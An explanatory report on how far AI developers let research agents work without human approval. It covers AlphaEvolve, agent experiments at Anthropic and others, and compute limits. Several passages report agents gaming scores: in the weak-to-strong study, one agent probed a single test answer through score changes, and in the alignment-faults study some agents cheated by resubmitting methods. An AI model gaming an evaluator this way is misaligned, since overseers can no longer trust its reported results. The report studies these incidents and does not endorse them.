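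Outside reviewers can't publish everything they see, either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would show others how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

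Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish measurements like its own. OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Under either proposal, the figures would be comparable only if the companies also agreed on what to count.

### What the figures leave out about human gating

None of these figures measures how often an agent must stop for approval. Work at AL4 could involve a single review at the end or an approval before every experiment, since a person supervises in both cases. A developer could also reach 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday while requiring approval for every step, if it ran enough projects in parallel.

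OpenAI's intervention rate comes closer to measuring gating, but an intervention isn't an approval. If someone approves an agent's plan ten times without changing anything, the task may count as free of interventions. An agent that is free to act without approval, but is repeatedly interrupted because it keeps making mistakes, would have a higher intervention rate despite its looser gating.

Anthropic's monitoring figures show that people can't be approving every action its agents take. Spending just six seconds on each of the billion decisions the agents made in August would take about 1.7 million hours, or a month's full-time work from some 10,000 people. The figures don't show how many of the larger decisions, such as launching an expensive experiment, still require a person's approval.

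The closest thing to a direct measure comes from an earlier study Anthropic made of its own staff, when its most capable models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The study's summary, *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, reports that the number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. The increase could have come from staff removing approval steps or from a better model needing less clarification. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would have to report how often its rules make an agent stop, how long the agent then waits, and how often the reviewer changes the agent's next step.

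## AlphaEvolve and other optimisation against an automatic score

An agent can work without a person's approval when an automatic evaluator, a program that scores the agent's output, can separate good work from bad. If the goal is faster code, for example, a program can time each new version and compare its output with the old version's. With a good evaluator, a developer can let agents try thousands of changes and look only at the best.

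AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to improve algorithms, is the best-documented system of this kind inside an AI developer. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works and what Google has used it for. The paper is by the team that built the system, so the results below are Google's own measurements.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A person starts by writing the evaluator, supplying a program to improve, and marking which parts of the program may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. The evaluator runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. For a mathematical problem, the evaluator might be a few lines of code, while for a machine learning problem it might train a whole model and test it.

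AlphaEvolve then runs a loop. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few other good ones as examples, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. A language model responds with an edit, which gives a block of the existing code and the block that should replace it. AlphaEvolve makes the edit, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program with its scores for use in later prompts. In the 2025 version, two Google models wrote the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones.

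Some edits break the program or make it worse. To use less chip time on these, the evaluator can test in stages, giving every candidate a small, easy test and saving harder ones for those that do well. Suppose the easy test takes 1 chip-hour and the full test takes 100 (invented numbers). Fully testing 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 chip-hours, but if the easy test eliminates nine in ten, the total falls to 11,000. A reviewer who stops a bad experiment on its first morning saves chip time in the same way.

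AlphaEvolve's database keeps the top-scoring programs and also good programs that work differently. If every prompt started from the current best program, the search could get stuck making small changes to one design. AlphaEvolve took 15 edits to reach its best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

FunSearch, Google's earlier system, needed millions of suggestions from its models and an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to test each one. Testing 2,000 suggestions at that rate would take 200,000 compute-hours, so a developer without spare chips couldn't run many of these searches at once.

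Thousands of candidates are still too many for people to review. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its training pipelines. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes around the clock. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The search would also have to pause repeatedly for review, because new candidates build on earlier ones.

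Novikov and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see how much it contributed. They used two mathematical tasks: finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one (the kissing number problem).

On the matrix task they tested five reduced versions:

- one gave the models the same starting program every time, with no database of earlier attempts;
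- one left background information about the problem out of the prompts;
- one used only a single small language model;
- one allowed changes to a single function rather than the whole file;
- one switched off a feature that lets the models improve their own instructions.

All five did worse than the full system. Only the first two were tested on the kissing number problem, and both did worse there too.

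The result for the small language model is the most relevant to competition between developers, because it suggests that a developer with a better model will get more out of the same evaluator. But the evidence comes from only three runs per setting on mathematical problems, and results may differ for data centres or training code. None of the ablations included human approval, so they don't show how much time it would add.

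### Four uses at Google

The first project concerned Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still free, and no new job can then use those processors. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing machines, starting from the one Google already used. The rule it found gives each machine a score:

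score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity (CPU) that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg takes some other objectives into account but otherwise picks the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 8 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3.0. Another has 5 cores and 32 GB free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the score is −(0.8 + 0.25 + 0.3125 + 3.2), or about −4.56. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. That machine then has 4 cores and 8 GB left, enough for another job of the same size. The second machine would have had 24 GB left but only one core.

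The last two terms of the formula account for most of this difference, since m/c + c/m is lowest when c and m are equal. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of spare capacity.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. After the new rule beat the old one on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, Google adopted it across its fleet. Google's measurements since then show that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. In a fleet of a million identical machines (an invented number), that would equal the capacity of 7,000 machines. But the fleet runs Google's other products as well as its AI research, and Novikov and colleagues don't say how much of the recovered capacity went to the research.

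According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had already been in production for over a year, so Google had benefited from it for that long before its rivals could read about it.

The second project sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. One important kernel in Gemini's training multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shape, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. Engineers either write a rule for choosing the size or search again whenever the shapes change. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule by timing candidates on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the one Google's experts had written, which reduced Gemini's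 training time by 1%.

These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 18.7% less time, so for this to save 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken about 1/18.7 of the total time. By Amdahl's law, even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only that 5%.

A 1% saving on a 100-day training run is one day. The saving in engineers' time may be worth more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of dedicated engineering. Google DeepMind's announcement, published two days before the paper, puts the engineering time at weeks, so the size of this saving is uncertain, but in either case kernel engineers could move on to other problems much sooner.

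In the third project, AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But the software that turns a circuit description into a chip layout independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve found it earlier in the design process, but the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

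The last project was to speed up FlashAttention, a common way to compute attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other. A compiler had already translated the code into instructions for GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) and heavily optimised them. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output directly and sped up the FlashAttention kernel by 32% and the code around it by 15%. The kernel is part of a model that Google runs at large scale, so the change would save inference compute rather than training time.

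### The checks that people kept

People chose all four problems and decided how to score the results. In two projects they also checked the finished code. TPU designers validated the circuit change, and experts confirmed that the final FlashAttention code was correct for every possible input. During the search, an automatic test had compared each FlashAttention candidate with the original code on random inputs, which can miss errors that occur only in rare cases.

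Novikov and colleagues describe no such proof for the scheduling rule or the matrix kernel, and rely instead on correctness by construction. AlphaEvolve could change only a part of the system that can't produce a wrong answer. Before the new scheduling rule ranks machines, Borg excludes any that are unavailable or can't run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that was too small. Similarly, a bad choice of tiles would make a matrix multiplication slower without changing the answer.

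A program can still earn a high score because it happens to suit the evaluator's examples. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of roughly 11%. Karpathy considers the improvements real, but some were changes to the random seed, which determines the random choices in a training run. A lucky seed can raise a score without improving the method.

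Held-out tests guard against this by scoring the result on examples the search never used. For the matrix kernel, Google collected matrix shapes from its users, gave half to AlphaEvolve and kept the other half for testing. For the scheduling rule, Google tested the rule on recent workloads and then measured its effect on real machines.

With these two safeguards, nobody had to look at the thousands of rejected candidates. A slow rule got a low score, and a rule that worked only on the training examples failed the held-out test. Google also found the winning scheduling rule easy to inspect because it is only a few lines long. This was one reason Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network that engineers can't read in the same way.

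A developer that had to approve every candidate would get very little from a system like AlphaEvolve. But a cautious developer could let the search run and have an expert spend two days reviewing the winning program. If the project used to take several months, those two days would be a small delay. A good evaluator accounts for most of the time saved, and a developer can write one and still have people review the final result.

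### Uses since 2025

Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. Google now uses it regularly in designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better policies for managing caches (small, fast stores of frequently used data), a job that had taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, it cut the data written to storage per request by 20%. It also suggested compiler techniques that reduced the storage space that software takes up by nearly 9%.

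In the update, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says a circuit design from AlphaEvolve was so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into its next TPUs. The 2025 paper described a simple rewrite that other software had also found. Dean is either talking about a later design or describing the same one more generously.

The update gives far less detail than the paper about how Google tested these improvements, and some of them, such as the one to Spanner, have little to do with building better AI models. They are also successes that Google chose to publish. Google reports that AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on about 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems and matched it on about 75%. It has given no such rates for its engineering projects, so outsiders can't tell how many of those searches found nothing useful.

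In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. They supply a starting program and an evaluator, and can run the evaluator on their own machines. Klarna says AlphaEvolve doubled the speed of its training pipeline and improved the model. That gain is much bigger than the 1% for Gemini, probably because Klarna's pipeline had more room for improvement. A director at the software company JetBrains told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that its engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. These accounts come from Google's marketing, but they show that other companies can now buy the search method. A developer would need better models, more chips or better evaluators to get more out of it than its rivals.

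Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) summarises a November Financial Times interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August. He credits AI that helps to develop its successors with speeding up work on Gemini, and says human oversight will remain essential. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), a German report on Kavukcuoglu's statements, agents now control part of the compute set aside for Gemini and run their own experiments on it. In some parts of the research, they test hypotheses by building and training trial models and evaluating the results. Google plans to increase the agents' share, but no automatic process yet produces a new Gemini model from start to finish. Neither report gives the size of that share or says how much faster the work has become.

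### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic tests each Claude model it releases on a fixed task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

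The size of a speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic warns against taking this result to mean that it can train its real models 52 times as fast. Cunningham and Shetty give an extreme example from another benchmark, where switching from plain Python to an optimised library made one program 142 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's gain on the Gemini kernel, which Google's experts had already tuned, was 23%.

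The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they all worked on the same task. The speed-up they achieved grew about 17-fold in eleven months. The human figure is harder to interpret because it covers at most one working day. A researcher with several weeks might achieve a speed-up well above 4 times, as Google's kernel engineers presumably did when they spent months on a single kernel.

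### Why easy gains may run out

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple. A robot picks faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and the robot is an agent working without human help. The share of apples left on the tree is:

apples left = λ·e^(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

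Here λ is the share of the apples that agents can reach, x_A and x_H are spending on agents and people, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which agents and people find apples still on the tree. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and, for the same money, find those four times as fast as people do (λ = 0.4, r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.25, all invented values). The table shows the share of all apples that agents and people would each pick alone.

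| Units of spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 35% | 39% |
| 4 | 39% | 63% |
| 8 | 40% | 86% |

Agents start out ahead but have almost nothing left to pick after four units of spending. The best plan in this example is to spend the first 0.69 units on agents, which gets half the apples within their reach, and the rest on people, who from then on find more apples than agents would for the same money.

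If the model is right, agents give a one-time boost to progress rather than a permanently higher speed. Running twice as many agents doesn't help much, because they all look for the same easy improvements. The advantage of requiring fewer approvals would also be temporary. Suppose two developers have equally capable agents, and one finds all the easy improvements in a week while the other takes a month because it stops for approvals. The first is ahead for about three weeks, until the second has found the same improvements. It gets ahead again when a better AI model arrives, but it stays ahead only if new models come so quickly that its rival never catches up.

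Cunningham and Shetty draw evidence from a public contest to train a model as fast as possible to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Since May 2024, contestants have set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. AI systems helped with four of the recent records. Two of these saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow Python loops with library calls and the other by combining two operations on the chip. Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest in October 2024, saved 21%, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because training still took 31 minutes when Muon arrived and there was far more time left to save.

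Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could improve a leading algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week. Elsewhere in the essay they estimate around a month of professional work, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

One reply is that better models can find harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty accept this and expect each new generation of models to bring another round of improvements. Anthropic's test supports this, since Mythos Preview found large speed-ups in code that Opus 4 had made only 3 times as fast. Some agents can already find fairly hard improvements. Cunningham and Shetty cite a system, TTT-Discover, that made a GPU kernel more than 15% faster than the best human versions.

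New easy improvements can also appear, because a new type of chip or model design needs new kernels that nobody has tuned yet. The equation leaves this out, although Cunningham and Shetty recognise that human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. It also leaves out the compute needed to test each idea.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider a robot that grows taller by eating the apples it picks, as agents might become more capable by improving the methods used to train their successors. This could lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution keeps speeding up progress while human labour and compute stay fixed, but only if there were enough apples just above the robot's current reach. They state this condition in terms of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.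 Each doubling of the agents' time horizon would have to produce improvements that more than double it again in the next generation.

Nobody knows how many fairly simple improvements remain. Cunningham and Shetty think agents will have a harder time with pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model, because testing a change at full scale is expensive. They expect agents to do better with prompts and the software around a model, where each idea is cheap to test.

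## Research without a fixed score and the need for human judgement

When an agent tries to make code faster, a timer shows whether a change worked. Many research questions have no such measure. Suppose a developer wants to know why its model loses track of long conversations. Someone has to decide whether this question deserves attention ahead of others, whether a cause suggested by an experiment is real or an accident of the conversations in the test, and whether to stop if three weeks of experiments lead nowhere. Researchers call the ability to make these decisions well "research taste".

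An agent that works without approval makes many of these decisions itself. How much a developer gains from loose gating therefore depends on how good the agent's judgement is.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

Anthropic's April 2026 project addressed an open research question, but its results could be scored. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, whose answers they can't reliably check. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the aim is to train the strong model to outperform the weak one.

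With the weak model's own performance as the floor and that of a strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling, the score is:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80% (invented numbers), a method that raised the strong model to 64.6% would recover 23% of the gap, and one that raised it to 79.4% would recover 97%.

The two researchers and the agents recovered these shares. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The researchers spent a week tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

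The agents had more time than the two researchers, who would have put in 112 hours at eight hours a day for a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with working code for the researchers' methods. But $18,000 is a small sum for an AI developer, so the result would matter even if people could have matched it with more time.

People gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. When Wen and colleagues left out these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. More detailed instructions didn't help. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence from proposal to full training did worse than agents that were free to run a small test first. A fixed sequence is different from an approval requirement, but a developer that wants approval at each stage has to define the stages.

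The agents also gamed the score in ways that the researchers had not predicted. One agent changed its answer to just one test question and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. Both tricks raise the score without answering the research question, and people had to judge that they didn't count.

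Wen and colleagues also applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding tasks. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. This method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models and was not the one that recovered 97%. The researchers suspect that they drew too little information from the larger model. One failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' ideas can't scale, but no published evidence shows that the 97% result has led to a better commercial model.

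### Ten known faults and 28 researchers

In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes. The score combined three to five public benchmarks. The evaluator disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

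Another AI model, not a person, had to read and approve the code for each method before it could run, so reviewing every attempt took no human time. A later check by AI monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck.

Within 48 hours, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

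For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents learned from every result. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved each score by 3 points, the top one would still score about 8 points above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also point out that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

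In a fairer test of human direction, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to contradict the April result, but the April directions were broad areas that kept the agents apart, while the August ones were specific ideas. The August agents had also all read a survey of the field, which may have given them enough places to start. In both studies, people still chose the problem and decided how to measure success.

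In a test closer to a developer's real work, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimised against the same kind of automated audit that measured the result, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Even so, this is better evidence that such agents can contribute to commercial models than the April project was.

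### Choosing the next step in real research

Neither study shows how well agents would choose without a score. Anthropic tested this on real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course, gave several Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

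These figures come only from moments when the researcher's choice turned out badly, so a model could win with almost any sensible alternative. They therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The overall result depends on how often researchers go astray. If q is the share of moments at which they do, and the two sets are typical of bad and good choices, then:

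share of moments at which the model does better = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If researchers go astray at one moment in ten, the model does better than they do only 24% of the time. They would have to go astray at 68% of moments for the model to do better half the time. These figures are rough, because many real choices are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% covers several models. The judge may also have rated some suggestions as equally good, so the researcher didn't necessarily do better in the remaining 80%.

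The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models faced the same moments. But there were only 129 of them, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led.

The two results suggest using agents for a second opinion. A researcher who compares a model's suggestion with their own plan might catch some detours, but a developer that always let the model decide would also lose many good choices.

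### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions with no score to optimise. The questions came from two papers, not yet public, that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for chips. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

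The agents did all the research engineering themselves, including repairing broken GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But both reviewers rejected the finished papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist.

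AI reviewers had pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own review program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent used up its budget in just over two days and also failed to make a novel contribution.

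Approving every command would probably not have saved these projects, because the engineering was sound. A researcher who looked at the second project after 14 hours might have asked for a larger test before letting the agent drop its best idea. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, so nobody knows how much a single well-timed review would have helped.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report finding nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Yet the reviewers' specific complaints, such as broad conclusions from a few artificial tests, would be serious in any paper.

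Agents can also fail when a scientist has supplied the direction, so their failures can't all be blamed on a poor choice of problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents follow-up problems in the computational and physical sciences, with directions from the original papers' authors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that none of the 135 attempts by nine agents met all three of the benchmark's standards. Only 21 met the first, on research integrity, which requires, for example, that the reported numbers match the recorded results. An AI model graded the attempts, and the marking was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a standard.

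### Whether research taste will stay a human advantage

Several studies have tried to measure research taste directly. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose small experiments based on recent papers and rank them before anyone ran them. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but the agents' rankings were much less useful than their ideas. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the best of its five proposals more often than chance would predict, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better pick than whichever experiment the agent had written down first.

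Other studies compare models' choices with researchers'. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents fell well short of matching what human researchers went on to pursue. The agents were better at finding the general directions than at turning them into specific approaches. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) reports that models often passed over the direction a paper's authors had recommended. A model's idea might be better than the researchers', but these comparisons would still count it as a failure.

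Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste if enough variety produces equally good results. Nine agents that try nine different approaches don't need to know in advance which will work. This argument is good when each trial uses few resources and a score identifies the winner, but much weaker when someone has to judge the results, as with the two questions Kirgis and colleagues used.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that taste is improving. It gave models and human experts the same eight research problems. A separate coding agent ran all the experiments, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score with less than half the compute. Among leading models, this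 efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

All eight problems came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored smaller gains, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the human experts' solutions contained a truly new component.

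These results make it hard to argue that judgement as a whole is a permanent human advantage. Models already choose experiments well on a fixed problem with a clear score, but nobody has yet shown that agents are good at choosing the problem, and developers don't seem to rely on them for it. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading developers let agents set research agendas or make budget decisions.

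Anthropic argues that progress could speed up even if Claude never develops good research taste. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If agents do most of this work, each researcher can direct far more of it. Anthropic also thinks taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

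The first part of this argument is fairly convincing for a race that lasts months rather than decades, because neither developer is likely to depend on another breakthrough like the Transformer in that time. But incremental work also needs judgement, since someone has to notice when a fix only appeared to work. Medium-sized ideas matter too, such as Muon, a training method that people invented for the GPT-2 speed contest. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research, and no developer has published a breakdown.

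If the incremental view is right, a developer can drop most step-by-step approvals and lose little, as long as experienced people still choose the problems and decide when to abandon an approach. These decisions come up a few times in a project rather than every six minutes. A rival's best researchers would have less time for these decisions if they spent the day approving commands. But researchers' time for choosing is limited even without those approvals. Anthropic says its staff, working with Claude, already produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

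## Compute as a limit on the advantage

Testing an idea takes chips as well as people. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 1,000 chips for experiments and a typical experiment uses 100 of them for a day. The developer can then run ten experiments a day. If its researchers design only eight, some chips sit idle, and agents that design more will speed up the work. But if agents already design 40 a day, dropping approvals might raise that to 50, and the developer would still run only ten. Its only gain would be more experiments to choose from.

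The agents also run on the same chips as experiments and customer workloads, so any chip time they use is unavailable for either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more compute than it has.

### How developers divide their compute

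The most detailed breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models, so not all of it counts as experiment compute. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which include projections for the end of the year.

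Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
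| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | Not disclosed |

These are shares of spending, not of calculations performed. Chips perform fewer calculations per dollar in research than in a final training run, because they stand idle between experiments, when jobs fail and while someone looks for a bug.

Tom's Hardware estimated the Anthropic figure from the prospectus. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in those six months, of which at most 27% went to serving customers and perhaps another 7% to free use of Claude. The rest includes final training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude, and Anthropic doesn't separate them.

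Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the research agents use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports only that the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company rose 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have reached 5% or 50%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on what developers spend on inference compute for research and found none. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading developer with automated research would use 5–10% of its compute to run the agents, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data.

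### A formula for labour and compute

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how well extra labour can make up for it. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

output = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether people or agents supply it. Both start at 1, so output does too. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer producing the same output at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per unit of labour. The formula doesn't work at σ = 1, where output is instead the square root of K × L. This is a case of the Cobb-Douglas function that METR applied to code.

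Suppose agents give a developer ten times the labour while its compute stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5 and the two have equal weight, output rises to 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times its original level.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
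| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles output, and ten times the labour achieves most of that increase.

A high elasticity can't hold for every mix of inputs. At σ = 2, a developer with ten times the labour and no compute would still produce 2.5 times its original output, which makes no sense in a field where people test ideas by training models. Labour might replace compute quite well when a developer loses a tenth of its chips, but very badly when it loses nine-tenths.

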